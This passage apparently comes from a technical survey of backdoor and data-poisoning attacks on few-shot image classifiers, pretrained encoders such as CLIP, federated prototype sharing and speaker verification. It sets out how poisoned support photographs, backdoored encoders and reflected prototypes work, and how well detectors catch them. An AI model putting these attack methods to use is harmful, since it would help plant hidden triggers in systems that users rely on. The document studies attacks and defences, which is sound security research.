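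The pixel limit was also generous. On the paper's scale, each pixel could change by up to 30% of the brightness range, nearly ten times FLBA's limit. Oldewage and colleagues call such changes mostly imperceptible, which is hard to believe at that size. In a run with only 20% of the support set poisoned, the joint attack reduced accuracy from 68.8% to 32.4% with the attacker's own encoder, but only from 55.1% to 51.7% with the second ResNet18.

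They tried four ways of improving transfer:

- starting the calculation from ordinary adversarial examples
- varying the clean support images during the calculation
- randomly disabling or disturbing parts of the encoder's adjustment
- relabelling the attacker's copy of the support set with the victim classifier's own predictions

Only relabelling helped the attack significantly. With half the support set poisoned, it lowered accuracy with the second ResNet18 from 28.9% to 19.2%. Even then, the joint poison was not significantly better than ordinary adversarial examples, which lowered accuracy to 21.4%. Relabelling also requires the attacker to query the victim's classifier, which may not exist yet when the ecologist is still collecting photographs.

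A backdoor is probably harder to transfer between encoders than an attack that only lowers accuracy. The poison can lower accuracy by moving a prototype in many directions, but for a backdoor it has to move the prototype towards the trigger region in an encoder the attacker has never used.

### When the encoder is public

Transfer matters less if the victim downloads a popular encoder, because the attacker can download it too. A ProtoNet uses the encoder unchanged, so the attacker's copy is exact. An attacker who uploads poisoned photographs to a public site doesn't need to target a particular victim, because poison computed for one popular encoder could affect anyone who uses those photographs with that encoder.

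Liu and colleagues also ran FLBA on four of CLIP's image encoders, using miniImageNet photographs:

| Measure | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 94.4% | 81.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| BA | 86.6% | 91.1% | 95.4% | 95.9% |

Liu and colleagues do not name the classifier they used for these results, but it was again probably Baseline++ rather than ProtoNet. They also give no accuracies for clean CLIP classifiers, so we don't know how much the attack lowers accuracy.

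They attribute the high success rates to CLIP's larger training set. They say it helps CLIP's encoders separate classes well, and a trigger computed through such an encoder can move images far from the normal ones. In the toy model, good separation alone would not help the attacker, because success depends on how far the trigger moves an image relative to the distance between classes. A more accurate encoder also isn't always more vulnerable, since ResNet101 had higher accuracy than the other ResNet but a lower ASR.

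Choosing the wrong public encoder would probably still hinder the attacker. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) altered test images to move their embeddings as far as possible, with the same pixel limit as FLBA. They used 18 public encoders, including several sizes of DINOv2. Alterations computed with one encoder rarely worked on another. They worked more often between different sizes of the same model, but not reliably.

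The attacker may not need an exact copy of the encoder if the user has only lightly adapted it. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked DINOv2 using its public version, accuracy was 0.2% on the original encoder and 10.4% after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters. The attack had little effect after full fine-tuning, with accuracy at 92.4%.

Some evidence also suggests that a single pattern can work across encoders. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a method for computing universal perturbations that transfer between CLIP encoders, datasets and tasks. Such a pattern might suit the visible-trigger attack, which needs a trigger that is strong in many encoders. But neither this method nor that of Pulfer and colleagues poisons a support set, and no published test appears to have measured whether poisoned support photographs transfer between CLIP, DINOv2 and later encoders.

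Lai and colleagues, who study few-shot classifiers built on models that link images and text, assume that the attacker knows everything about the data and the model. This assumption is sensible for a defence meant to hold in the worst case, but it is not evidence that real attackers have this knowledge.

### Finding out which encoder the victim uses

An attacker who can send images to a classifier may be able to identify its encoder. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with a list of candidate encoders. For each candidate, the attacker starts from random pixels and creates images whose embeddings nearly match those of ordinary photographs. The match should hold only under that candidate. The attacker then sends both sets of images to the classifier. If the images made for one candidate get the same labels as the photographs much more often than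 the images made for the others, that candidate is probably the hidden encoder.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on 18 image-classification services, built from six encoders and three datasets. It identified the encoder in 16 and returned no answer for the other two. When they removed the correct encoder from the list of candidates for six of the services, the method named a wrong encoder once. It required about a million queries to each candidate encoder, which they estimate would cost about $100 per candidate at commercial prices.

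Their services used small trained networks to classify the embeddings, but the same idea should work on a ProtoNet, because two images with the same embedding always receive the same label. However, the attacker has to identify the encoder before supplying the poison, so there must already be a classifier to query, such as one the ecologist built earlier with the same encoder.

### What else the attacker may need to know

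The attacker may not know which other species the ecologist will include. Tan and colleagues tested whether their poisoned support images, which carry no trigger, still worked when the other classes in the task changed. They used ProtoNets and two other few-shot classifiers, and always kept the same model. The attack carried over to new tasks, but was less successful when they also changed the support images of the attacked class. FLBA's attractive perturbation has an advantage here, because the attacker computes it for each photograph separately, without using the other classes.

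How the user prepares the photographs could also matter. Pulfer and colleagues note that their alterations stop working after transformations such as resizing or flipping. Photographs are routinely resized before an encoder processes them, so an attacker who has the right encoder but wrongly guesses how the ecologist resizes them might still fail.

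## Can the trigger be planted in the encoder before the classes are known?

An attacker who supplies the encoder can plant a trigger in it without knowing which classes a user will later define. In the published attacks on image classifiers, the attacker still chooses a target class in advance, and the attack works only if the user includes that class. None of these attacks appears to have been tested on a ProtoNet, although one was tested on a classifier that works similarly.

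An attacker who supplies the encoder doesn't have to guess which one the victim uses, and can get a strong trigger more easily. Liu and colleagues had to search for a patch that moved image embeddings far under a clean encoder. An attacker who trains the encoder can pick any patch and train it to map every image with that patch to the same small region of the embedding space.

The ecologist determines where the prototypes will be by later choosing five species and photographing them, so the attacker does not control their positions. If those photographs are clean, the prototype closest to the trigger region is the attacker's target in only about one task in five. To do better, the attacker can train the encoder to put the trigger region where a particular class is likely to be, or put the region anywhere and later slip a triggered photograph into the support set.

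### Aiming the trigger at an expected class

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, aimed the trigger at a class they expected the user to include. The attacker needs a set of unlabelled images and at least one *reference image*, an ordinary photograph of the target class. Let $f$ be the clean encoder, $f'$ the backdoored one, $r$ the reference image, $T(x)$ the triggered version of an image $x$, and $s$ the cosine similarity. Starting from $f$, the attacker trains $f'$ to minimise

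$$-\,\text{mean}_x\, s\big(f'(T(x)),f'(r)\big)\;-\;\lambda_1\, s\big(f'(r),f(r)\big)\;-\;\lambda_2\,\text{mean}_x\, s\big(f'(x),f(x)\big).$$

The first term moves triggered images towards the reference image. The second keeps the reference image where the clean encoder put it, so a later classifier still recognises it. The third does the same for ordinary images, which preserves accuracy.

In their main test, the trigger was a white 10 × 10 square on a 32 × 32 image, and the reference was a truck photograph from the internet. They trained a small classifier on the encoder's embeddings of STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. With the backdoored encoder, the ASR was 99.7%, compared with 10.4% for the same trigger on a clean encoder. Accuracy stayed at about 76%. Without the second term, the ASR fell to 59.2%. Without the third, accuracy fell to 50.1% and the ASR to 9.1%, because the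 classifier no longer recognised the truck.

That classifier had 5,000 labelled training images, so the test was far from few-shot. A second experiment, using CLIP, is closer to a ProtoNet. CLIP can classify images without labelled examples by embedding a sentence such as "A photo of a truck" for each class and choosing the class whose sentence embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. Each sentence embedding serves as a prototype. Jia and colleagues backdoored only the image encoder and left these prototypes unchanged.

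| Task | ASR with clean encoder | ASR with backdoored encoder | Accuracy with clean encoder | Accuracy with backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (objects) | 10.1% | 99.96% | 94.6% | 92.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2.0% | 99.8% | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6% | 100% | 11.7% | 11.2% |

The STL-10 result is the most informative, because the classifier was accurate and the trigger had no effect on the clean encoder. On SVHN, the classifier was barely better than guessing among ten digits, and the trigger produced the target label more than half the time even on the clean encoder.

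### What this implies for a ProtoNet

If the encoder gives every triggered image the same embedding as the reference image, a ProtoNet gives them all the same label as the reference. The attack then succeeds on every triggered image in tasks where the ProtoNet classifies the reference correctly, and on none in the other tasks. Jia and colleagues saw the same dependence in their trained classifier when they tried three photographs of trucks as references. The attack success rate was 99.7% with the photograph that the classifier recognised, but 11.6% and 0.2% with the two that it mislabelled.

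The clean ProtoNet that Liu and colleagues tested classified 69.9% of ordinary queries correctly. With an encoder of that quality and a randomly chosen reference image, the average ASR would therefore be about 70%. This is an estimate from the geometry, and an attacker could raise the ASR by choosing a typical photograph as the reference.

Using several references also helps. The first term then becomes an average over the references, and it is smallest when a triggered image points in the average direction of their embeddings. The attacker is in effect building a kingfisher prototype before the ecologist does. If kingfisher embeddings have an average squared distance of $\sigma^2$ from their true mean, the average of $m$ references and the ecologist's prototype from K photographs differ by an average squared distance of

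$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1m+\frac1K\right).$$

With five photographs per class, this falls from $1.2\,\sigma^2$ with one reference to $0.3\,\sigma^2$ with ten. Taking more clean photographs also reduces it, because the ecologist's prototype becomes more predictable. A larger clean support set makes it harder to backdoor a ProtoNet with one poisoned photograph, but it can make this encoder attack more reliable.

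When Jia and colleagues used all three truck references together, the attack success rate was 99.2%. They conclude that the attack needs only one correctly classified reference to succeed. The averaging argument does not guarantee this for a ProtoNet, because two atypical references could shift the trigger region into another class.

A user would have trouble spotting the backdoor. Jia and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and flags a classifier if one class stands out. It flagged none of their three classifiers. They also trained a detector on hundreds of clean and backdoored encoders, and it was right 52% of the time on six new ones, where guessing would give 50%. PatchGuard, which limits the influence of any small part of an image, reduced the ASR to between 46% and 60% but could not guarantee that any prediction was correct.

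### How much does the attacker have to guess?

The attacker doesn't need the whole class list. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) describes an attack that poisons an encoder's pre-training images. It needs about three reference images and requires only that the later task include the target class. In three tasks that met this requirement, built from randomly drawn ImageNet classes, the attack success rate was 89.9%, 91.6% and 90.1%.

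These attacks can exploit contrastive learning, which many encoders use to learn without labels. It trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same image. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) describes an attacker who joins a triggered image and a reference image into one picture. One crop may then contain the trigger and another the reference, in which case training pulls their embeddings together. With 50 reference images of airplanes and 1% of the pre-training data poisoned, the attack success rate on STL-10 was 96.5%.

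If the ecologist's task doesn't include kingfishers, a trigger aimed at kingfishers sends images to whichever species has the closest prototype. The attacker can plant several triggers, each aimed at a different class, to make it more likely that the task includes one of them. Jia and colleagues put three in one encoder, using squares of different colours and positions for airplanes, horses and trucks. Each had an ASR of at least 99.7%, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. They tested no more than three classes at once, so it is unclear whether an encoder could hold a trigger for every bird species an ecologist might choose.

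Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BADBONE*, measured what happens when the attacker guesses the task wrong. Their attack targets visual prompt learning, in which the user freezes a trained network and learns a border of pixels to add around every image. The attacker learns a similar border on their own data and trains the network to respond to the trigger when such a border is present.

An attack prepared on STL-10 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.6% when the user's task was CIFAR-10, which has similar classes, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 54.2%. When the attack was prepared on photographs of faces, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 79.3%, but accuracy was only 11.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A user would notice that this classifier was useless. The high ASR may also mean only that the classifier gave most images the target label, with or without the trigger.

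This attack would not work directly on a ProtoNet, because the ProtoNet's user learns no border. Yang and colleagues tested the network on its original task and found that the trigger had no effect without a border.

### Adding a triggered photograph later

An attacker who can also reach the support set may not have to guess the target class. The attacker trains the encoder to map triggered images to one point, $g$, and later gets a triggered photograph into the ecologist's support set. That photograph's label becomes the target. A limited search found no published test of this combination, so the rest of this argument is inferred from the geometry.

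With one triggered photograph among five, the attack works if the target's clean prototype is less than 1.25 times as far from $g$ as the nearest other prototype is. An attacker using a clean encoder has to hope for this, but one who trains the encoder can arrange it by reserving a direction that ordinary images do not use. Let $L$ be the distance from $g$ to the flat part of the embedding space that ordinary images occupy. Suppose every prototype lies within a distance $R$ of the point in that part closest to $g$. Each prototype is then between $L$ and $\sqrt{L^2+R^2}$ away from $g$, so the attack works for every possible target if

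$$\sqrt{L^2+R^2}<1.25\,L,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad L>\tfrac43R.$$

At the minimum $L$, the poisoned photograph moves the target's prototype by at most a third of $R$, which may leave most clean kingfishers correctly labelled. If one photograph in 20 carries the trigger, $L$ has to be about three times $R$. The attacker chooses $L$ while training the encoder, so a larger support set would offer less protection than it does against an attacker with a clean encoder. Scaling every embedding to length 1 would limit $L$.

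Jia and colleagues have shown that an encoder can be trained to map triggered images close together, so the first half of the attack is plausible. With a backdoored encoder, poisoning one photograph might be enough, whereas Liu and colleagues altered all 25. The photograph might not need a visible patch, since the attacker could train the encoder to map images with a second, fainter pattern to the same point.

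This attacker needs access to both the encoder and the support set. Someone who publishes an encoder together with a labelled image collection would have access to both. The user could remove the link between trigger and label by using clean support photographs, but these would not protect against *BadEncoder*, where the trigger is aimed at a class the attacker expects.

### Backdoors in federated meta-learning

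In the federated experiments by Chen and colleagues on miniImageNet, the malicious participant targeted the arctic fox class. The attacker added a pattern to 100 photographs of yawls, a kind of sailing boat, and labelled them as arctic foxes. After training on these along with ordinary images, the attacker sent the server one update, multiplied by three to outweigh the others. Chen and colleagues call this a "one-shot attack", meaning one malicious update rather than one poisoned example.

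They measured how often the model labelled patterned yawls as arctic foxes after the user adapted it to a 5-way 5-shot task with clean photographs. The table gives the results for images the attacker had not trained on, including the CelebA face photographs that Chen and colleagues added in 2022.

| Dataset | Participants | ASR just after the update | ASR after more clean training | Further rounds of training |
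|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 4 | 77% | 50% | 50 |
| miniImageNet | 4 | 55% | 48% | 100 |
| CelebA | 4 | 90% | 67% | 100 |
| CelebA | 8 | 90% | 70% | 100 |

On miniImageNet, the attack also lowered accuracy on new classes from about 60% to 50%, which users might notice. On the other two datasets it had little effect on accuracy.

These results are weaker evidence about unknown classes than the few-shot setting suggests. The test tasks used classes from the shared training, and each included the target class. The attacker had trained on arctic fox images and knew how the model represented them. The backdoor also worked only when the pattern appeared on images of a chosen class, whereas a trigger in *BadEncoder* works on any image.

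The user's other classes also affected the ASR. When the user's support set included correctly labelled yawls, which gave a patterned yawl its own class to match, the ASR on miniImageNet just after the update was 32%. It was 50% when clean participants had seen yawls only during the shared training.

### Why comparing with trusted examples helps

In the defence that Chen and colleagues modelled on matching networks, let $x_k$ be one of the user's support photographs and $y_k$ its label, written as a vector with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere. The prediction for a query $x$ is

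$$\hat y=\sum_k a(x,x_k)\,y_k,$$

where the weights $a(x,x_k)$ are positive, add up to 1 and grow with the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. The user also trains a few numbers that control how much each feature counts and how sharply the weights favour the best match.

A malicious update can hide the backdoor in the encoder or in the last layer. Classifying images by comparing their embeddings removes the last layer, so an image of a yawl with the trigger pattern is classified as an arctic fox only if the encoder places it near the user's clean arctic fox images. The comparison does not prevent this, and *BadEncoder* trains an encoder to do it. The defence therefore also mixes the encoder's parameters with random ones.

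In the face experiments, the ASR depended on how much of the poisoned model the mixing kept. It remained at about 90% when the mixture kept 60% of the poisoned parameters. When the mixture kept 30%, the ASR was about 45% to 50% in the detailed results, slightly above the 40% in the paper's summary. Comparing embeddings was no safer for faces than training an ordinary last layer. With a last layer, the same 30% mixture lowered the ASR further, to between 20% and 30%, although accuracy was also lower, at about 60% compared with 70%.

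The comparison also assumes that the support photographs are clean. Suppose one of 25 carries the trigger and a triggered query has the same embedding, while the other 24 embeddings are at right angles to it. If the weights are proportional to $e^{10\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings, the poisoned photograph gets 99.9% of the weight and determines the label. It can do this because the label depends on the support set, which is also why clean photographs can override a poisoned last layer. Averaging in a ProtoNet dilutes the poisoned photograph's effect but doesn't remove this dependence.

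Chen and colleagues also tried a defence in which the server took the median of the participants' updates for each parameter. This blocked the attack with little loss of accuracy, because the tripled update was an outlier. However, the server has to see each participant's update for this, and such updates can reveal private training data.

### Speakers who enrol after the attack

The voice-recognition attack *MASTERKEY* comes closer to handling unknown classes, because its targets enrol with clean recordings that the attacker has never heard. A speaker-verification system stores the mean embedding of a few recordings from each person and accepts a caller's claim to be that person if the caller's embedding is similar enough to the mean. Guo and colleagues poisoned the recordings used to train the encoder and counted an attack as successful if this cosine similarity exceeded 0.75.

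Guo and colleagues first tried adding a single tone to every speaker's training recordings. After training, the tone's embedding lay close to one speaker and far from the others, so it could impersonate almost nobody else. A better trigger has to be close to every speaker's mean embedding, which can be achieved by placing it near the average of all the means. This also limits how far the poisoning shifts each mean. The researchers computed the average with a substitute encoder, so they did not need the victim's, and used a speech generator to turn it into a spoken sentence.

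The abstract reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% when 15% of each speaker's audio is poisoned. With the training method that uses speakers' means, only one of six systems reached 100% at that poisoning rate, and the other five ranged from 72.4% to 87.5%. At lower poisoning rates, the ASR on one system, VGG-M, fell as low as 43%, below the 52.2% that the trigger reached on the same system without any poisoning.

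The trigger let the attacker impersonate far more people when the poisoned data included more speakers. With poisoned recordings from 100 speakers, the attacker could impersonate 201 of 921 people outside that group. With 300 speakers the number rose to 862, and with 400 it reached all 921. Guo and colleagues had found that a new speaker is more likely to resemble someone in a large collection than in a small one. An attacker who doesn't know which bird species to target might likewise benefit from training on many species, but nobody appears to have tested this.

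The attack has an easier goal than a backdoor on a ProtoNet, because the trigger only has to be close enough to the person the caller names, even if it is equally close to everyone else. In a ProtoNet, a trigger region in the middle of the prototypes would favour no class.

A trigger can be similar to every speaker only if the speakers are, on average, similar to one another. Suppose one embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.75 with every speaker's mean. If each mean is scaled to length 1, the average of the means must be longer than 0.75. The square of that length is the average similarity between pairs of speakers, so this similarity must exceed 0.56. An encoder that places hundreds of different voices this close together can allow a universal trigger, whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

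The central position also makes the poison easier to find. Guo and colleagues mixed 50 poisoned recordings with 2,500 clean ones from 50 speakers, computed the average embedding of the whole set and removed every recording very close to it. This caught all 50 poisoned recordings and no clean ones.

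## Can an attacker poison prototypes that many parties share?

Zeng, Lou and colleagues released the *BAPFL* attack in September 2025. In one set of their simulations, an attacker who controlled two of 20 parties made the other parties' classifiers assign the attacker's label to 77% to 87% of images containing the trigger. The parties exchanged only class prototypes, so the attacker could not tamper with the victims' photographs or encoders. The experiments do not show how much of the attack's success comes from moving the prototypes and how much from the trigger.

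### How the parties share prototypes

Tan, Long and colleagues (2021), in *FedProto*, proposed prototype-based federated learning for parties whose data, classes and even network designs differ. In the earlier example of three hospitals classifying skin lesions, each hospital trains its own encoder and sends the server its local prototypes, one per diagnosis. If hospital $i$ has $n_{i,k}$ images of diagnosis $k$ and sends the prototype $c_{i,k}$, the server computes the global prototype

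$$g_k=\frac{\sum_i n_{i,k}\,c_{i,k}}{\sum_i n_{i,k}}$$

and returns it to the hospitals. Each hospital then trains further, with a penalty that grows with the distance between its embeddings and the global prototype of the same diagnosis. The cycle repeats for many rounds. A hospital that has never seen a diagnosis leaves it out.

This setting differs from the usual few-shot learning because the classes are known from the start, the encoders keep changing, and each party in the *BAPFL* tests had about 100 images per class. But Tan, Long and colleagues took the idea of a class mean from ProtoNets, and a party using their method can label a new image by finding the nearest prototype. A shifted global prototype therefore has the same effect as in a ProtoNet.

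As in a poisoned support set, malicious parties that hold a share $m$ of a class's images move the global prototype a fraction $m$ of the way towards the vector they send. They can choose this vector more freely than someone who poisons a support set, because they don't need to find a photograph that the encoder would map to it.

### Why ordinary backdoors mostly fail

Zeng and colleagues first tried a standard backdoor on MNIST handwritten digits, in which the malicious parties trained on triggered images labeled as the target class. The attack success rate was above 80% when the parties shared whole models, but only about 10% to 20% when they shared just prototypes.

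Zeng and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that poisoned prototypes influence only an honest party's encoder, while its last layer, which makes the decision, learns from honest data. The second is that some honest parties have no images of the target class, so their classifiers never learned to predict it. To test the second, they gave every party training images of the target class, and the ASR rose at every share of malicious parties they tried. They did not test the first separately.

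The first explanation applies only if the honest parties use a trained last layer, because a party that picks the nearest global prototype has no such layer to block the attack. The theoretical analysis in *BAPFL* assumes nearest-prototype classification, which casts some doubt on this explanation, but Zeng and colleagues do not specify which rule the honest parties used in the experiments.

### Reflecting the trigger prototype

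*BAPFL* has two steps. In the first, the malicious parties try to move the global prototype of each class away from triggered images of that class. They put the trigger on their own images, keep those whose embeddings lie furthest from the global prototype of their true class, and average them to get a *trigger prototype*, $t$. They then reflect $t$ across the line that runs from the origin through the global prototype $g$, and upload the reflected point

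$$r=2\,\frac{g^\top t}{g^\top g}\,g-t.$$

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, the global prototype for melanoma is $g=(4,0)$, and triggered melanoma images have the mean embedding $t=(3,2)$. The nearest point to $t$ on the line is $(3,0)$, so the reflected point is $r=(3,-2)$. If four of 20 equally large hospitals upload $r$ and the others upload $(4,0)$, the new global prototype is

$$0.8\,(4,0)+0.2\,(3,-2)=(3.8,\,-0.4).$$

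The global prototype's distance from the trigger prototype has grown from 2.24 to 2.53. Honest hospitals then train towards the new global prototype, so the shift can build up over time. If their prototypes moved all the way to it and $t$ stayed where it was, a second reflection would increase the distance to 2.89. Zeng and colleagues plotted the embeddings at rounds 80 and 160 and saw honest prototypes gradually converge on the manipulated global one.

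The reflection does not always increase this distance, although their proof states that it does. If $t=(1,1)$, the malicious hospitals upload $(1,-1)$, the global prototype moves to $(3.4,-0.2)$, and its distance from $t$ falls from 3.16 to 2.68. The reflection moves the prototype sideways, away from $t$, but also along the line towards it. With a fifth of the hospitals malicious, the distance grows only if $t$'s distance from the line is at least about 0.9 times its distance from $g$ along the line. A trigger that mainly shortens the embedding would not meet this condition.

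Zeng and colleagues also tried two simpler uploads: the trigger prototype reflected through the global prototype, $2g-t$, which always multiplies the distance by $1+m$, and the trigger prototype with every sign reversed, $-t$. On MNIST with 10% of the parties malicious, the ASR was 77.2% with $2g-t$, 87.1% with $-t$ and 87.1% with the reflection across the line. Since $2g-t$ guarantees a greater distance but was the least successful, distance alone cannot explain the attack's success. With 40% of the parties malicious, the three ASRs were within four percentage points of one another.

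Uploading the reflection of the trigger prototype $t$ across the line through the global prototype is easier to hide than uploading $-t$, which points almost the opposite way from an honest upload. The reflected vector has the same length as $t$ and makes the same angle with the global prototype.

Here the attacker pushes the prototype of an image's true class away, like the repulsion in the toy model, and changes the trigger so that triggered images land near the target's prototype. With a poisoned support set, the attacker instead draws the target's prototype towards the trigger region.

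### A trigger for every label

In the second step, the malicious parties compute a separate trigger for each label that any honest party uses. Each trigger has a pattern $p_y$ and a mask $m_y$ that controls where and how strongly the pattern covers the image. For the target label $y$, they adjust both to minimise

$$L\big(T_y(x),y\big)+\lambda_1\lVert f(T_y(x))-g_y\rVert+\lambda_2\lVert m_y\rVert_1+\lambda_3\lVert p_y\rVert,$$

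where $T_y(x)$ is the triggered image and $L$ is the error of the malicious party's own classifier when the correct answer is taken to be $y$. The second term pulls the embedding towards the target's global prototype, and the last two keep the trigger faint. The server sends the global prototypes to every party, so the attacker always knows where to aim.

Using many triggers deals with the problem of missing classes. If an honest hospital has no images of one target diagnosis, it will have images of another, and the attacker has a trigger for that one too. Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker may know which labels each honest party uses.

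The trigger still has to work in encoders that the attacker has never seen. FLBA's hidden poison failed when the attacker used the wrong encoder, but here every party trains its encoder to map a class to the same global prototype. The parties also seem to have used the same small network design within each main dataset. Tan, Long and colleagues intended the method to work across different designs too, where a trigger might transfer less well.

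### What the simulations found

Zeng and colleagues simulated 20 parties over 200 rounds, using MNIST, FEMNIST (another handwriting dataset) and CIFAR-10. Each party had about five of the ten classes. They compared *BAPFL* with two older attacks on federated learning. In model replacement, a malicious party scales up its update to outweigh the others. In the distributed backdoor attack, several malicious parties each train with a fragment of the trigger.

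The table shows the ASR on honest parties' classifiers. In the rows marked "distributed + reflection", the attack combines the older distributed trigger with the first step of *BAPFL*.

| Dataset | Attack | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious | 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Model replacement | 13.3% | 24.5% | 40.3% | 51.0% |
| MNIST | Distributed | 38.5% | 42.4% | 49.9% | 56.4% |
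| MNIST | Distributed + reflection | 62.2% | 69.4% | 71.5% | 75.6% |
| MNIST | *BAPFL* | 87.1% | 88.4% | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| FEMNIST | Model replacement | 13.7% | 34.2% | 18.7% | 28.5% |
| FEMNIST | Distributed | 11.7% | 18.0% | 21.1% | 41.7% |
| FEMNIST | Distributed + reflection | 60.3% | 69.7% | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| FEMNIST | *BAPFL* | 87.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Model replacement | 11.3% | 13.1% | 13.4% | 13.8% |
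| CIFAR-10 | Distributed | 10.3% | 10.6% | 13.5% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distributed + reflection | 45.6% | 47.9% | 49.9% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | *BAPFL* | 77.4% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 82.0% |

The older attacks reached as much as 56.4% on MNIST, compared with 10% to 20% in the first experiment. Sharing prototypes instead of models therefore protects against them somewhat, but not reliably.

Adding the reflection to the distributed attack raised the ASR by 19 to 52 percentage points. This is fairly direct evidence that poisoned prototypes can help a backdoor, because the type of trigger stayed the same. Replacing the distributed trigger with the optimised triggers added another 15 to 32 points.

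Zeng and colleagues conclude that both steps are essential, but they never tested the optimised triggers without the reflection. Those triggers closely resemble targeted universal adversarial patterns, which can work on clean classifiers, so they might succeed often even if every party uploaded honest prototypes. Consistent with this, going from two malicious parties to eight on FEMNIST raised the ASR of *BAPFL* by less than two points, although it quadruples how far the global prototype moves in a single round. Alternatively, the shift may build up over 200 rounds until even two malicious parties are enough. Testing the optimised triggers on parties trained without malicious uploads would show which explanation is right.

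It is also unclear which triggered images the ASR covers. The target label for an image of class $y$ was $9-y$, so the attack aimed to have 3s classified as 6s. If an honest party has five of the ten classes, chosen at random, it has the target class for an average of four ninths (about 44%) of its images. According to the paper, a party without the target class cannot predict it, so the ASR over all images could not be much above 44%. Perhaps Zeng and colleagues counted only images whose target class the party had. If so, the figures are correct for those images but overstate how often triggered images would get the attacker's label overall.

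BA was 97% to 98% on MNIST and 89% to 92% on FEMNIST under *BAPFL*, about the same as under the older attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the parties malicious, BA was 60.8%, against about 66% under the older attacks. Zeng and colleagues do not report accuracy without an attack.

Varying the number of classes per party, the number of images per class or how unevenly the data were distributed across parties never brought the ASR below 75%. Strengthening the pull towards the global prototypes also had little effect on the ASR. But with 40% of the parties malicious, making the pull five times as strong lowered BA on MNIST from 97% to 92%, which an honest party might notice.

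### Defences that compare prototypes

These tests included only one backdoor defence, *FedPD* (Tan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which uses cosine similarity to limit the influence of suspicious prototypes and pushes different classes apart. On MNIST, it reduced the ASR of *BAPFL* from 87.1% to 65.1% when 10% of the parties were malicious, and from 91.1% to 79.4% when 40% were. BA stayed at 97% to 98%. *BAPFL* also reached an ASR of 73% to 82% on FedPCL, a variant that aligns prototypes differently, but the FedPCL classifiers were only about 49% accurate on clean images.

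The geometry of the reflection may explain why cosine similarity is a weak test. *PPFPL* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar defence, in which two servers work on encrypted prototypes. The servers reject any prototype that the sender has not scaled to length 1, then compare each remaining one with the average of all of them. A prototype whose cosine similarity to the average falls below a threshold gets a weight of zero, and the others are weighted by their similarity.

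In the melanoma example, this defence would give the honest prototypes a similarity of 0.99 and the reflected ones 0.89. A threshold of 0.95 would catch the attack if all honest hospitals sent the same prototype, but real hospitals have different patients and cameras, so their prototypes differ and a threshold that strict might exclude some of them. With a lower threshold, the reflected prototypes would keep almost their full weight. If the attacker sent $-t$ instead, the similarity would be negative and easy to reject.

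Zhang and colleagues designed their defence for parties that corrupt images or labels to reduce accuracy, and they assume that fewer than half the parties are malicious. *Robust-PFedproto* describes a three-stage defence against data poisoning in general. Neither defence appears to have been tested against *BAPFL*.

A limited search found no 2026 reply to *BAPFL* and no new defence aimed at it. The closest work from that year is *ProtoGuard-SL*, which uses the consistency of class prototypes to detect backdoors in vertical split learning, where the parties hold different features of the same examples. It lowered the ASR from about 90% or more to between 3% and 8% on three datasets. Without the consistency component, the ASR was between 35% and 48%. A malicious party in *BAPFL* sends only a class mean, rather than part of each example's embedding as in vertical split learning, so the server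 has no individual embeddings to compare.

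## Can a user find the poisoned support examples?

Unlike the server in federated learning, the ecologist can examine every support photograph. This should reveal wrong labels and visible patches, but FLBA uses neither. Existing detectors work well on support sets poisoned without a trigger, but nobody appears to have tested one on a ProtoNet whose support set contains a hidden backdoor.

### Looking at the photographs

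Liu and colleagues show sample support sets for the attacks they tried. In the dirty-label attacks, photographs of wolves are labeled "bowl". In the Label-Consistent and TUAP attacks, photographs of bowls are labeled correctly but have an obvious patch. A user who sees the same patch on several photographs may become suspicious and watch for it in later queries. An attacker who poisons only one photograph avoids this repetition, and a single patch could pass for a logo.

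Liu and colleagues call FLBA's faint changes imperceptible, though they report no test with human viewers. Blended and WaNet also use faint triggers, but they give the poisoned photographs wrong labels, so anyone who can recognise the classes could find those photographs.

### Why outlier statistics are weak

Detectors for ordinary training sets often search for examples whose embeddings differ from the rest of their class. One common method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and removes the examples furthest out along it. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes applying this method to 50,285 examples of social-media text about health, with the aim of flagging the top 2%, and it flagged 873. In a support set of five photographs, one photograph is always furthest out along that direction, whether or not it is poisoned.

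A rule based on standard deviations is no better. Among K examples, none can lie more than

$$\frac{K-1}{\sqrt K}$$

standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme example also inflates the standard deviation. For K = 5 the limit is 1.79, so a rule that flags anything beyond two standard deviations can never flag a photograph. A rule set at three standard deviations needs at least 11 photographs per class.

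Comparing each photograph with the mean of the other four avoids this limit. In the toy model, a visible trigger on one kingfisher photograph must move its embedding by at least 1.67 times the distance between two class means, so that photograph would be conspicuous. In real classes, however, clean photographs also vary, and one of a kingfisher from behind may lie far from the others. Five photographs are too few to show the ecologist how much variation is normal. Even a threshold that wrongly flags only 5% of clean photographs would produce at least one false alarm in about 72% of clean sets of 25, if the errors were independent.

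In a one-shot task, the photograph's embedding is the class prototype, so its distance from the prototype is always zero. The ecologist would need examples from outside the support set to compare the photograph with others of its class.

Outlier statistics also fail when every photograph of a class has moved by the same amount. If the attacker adds a vector $v$ to each embedding $z_i$, the mean $\bar z$ moves by $v$ too, and

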